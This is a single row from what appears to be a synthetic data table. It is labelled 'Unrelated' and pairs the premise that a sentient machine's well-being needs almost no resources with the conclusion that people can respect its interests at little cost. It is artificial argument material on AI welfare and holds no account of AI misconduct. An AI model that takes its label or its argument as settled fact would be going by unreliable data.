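| Unrelated | A sentient machine's well-being requires almost no resources | People can respect its interests without giving up anything important |
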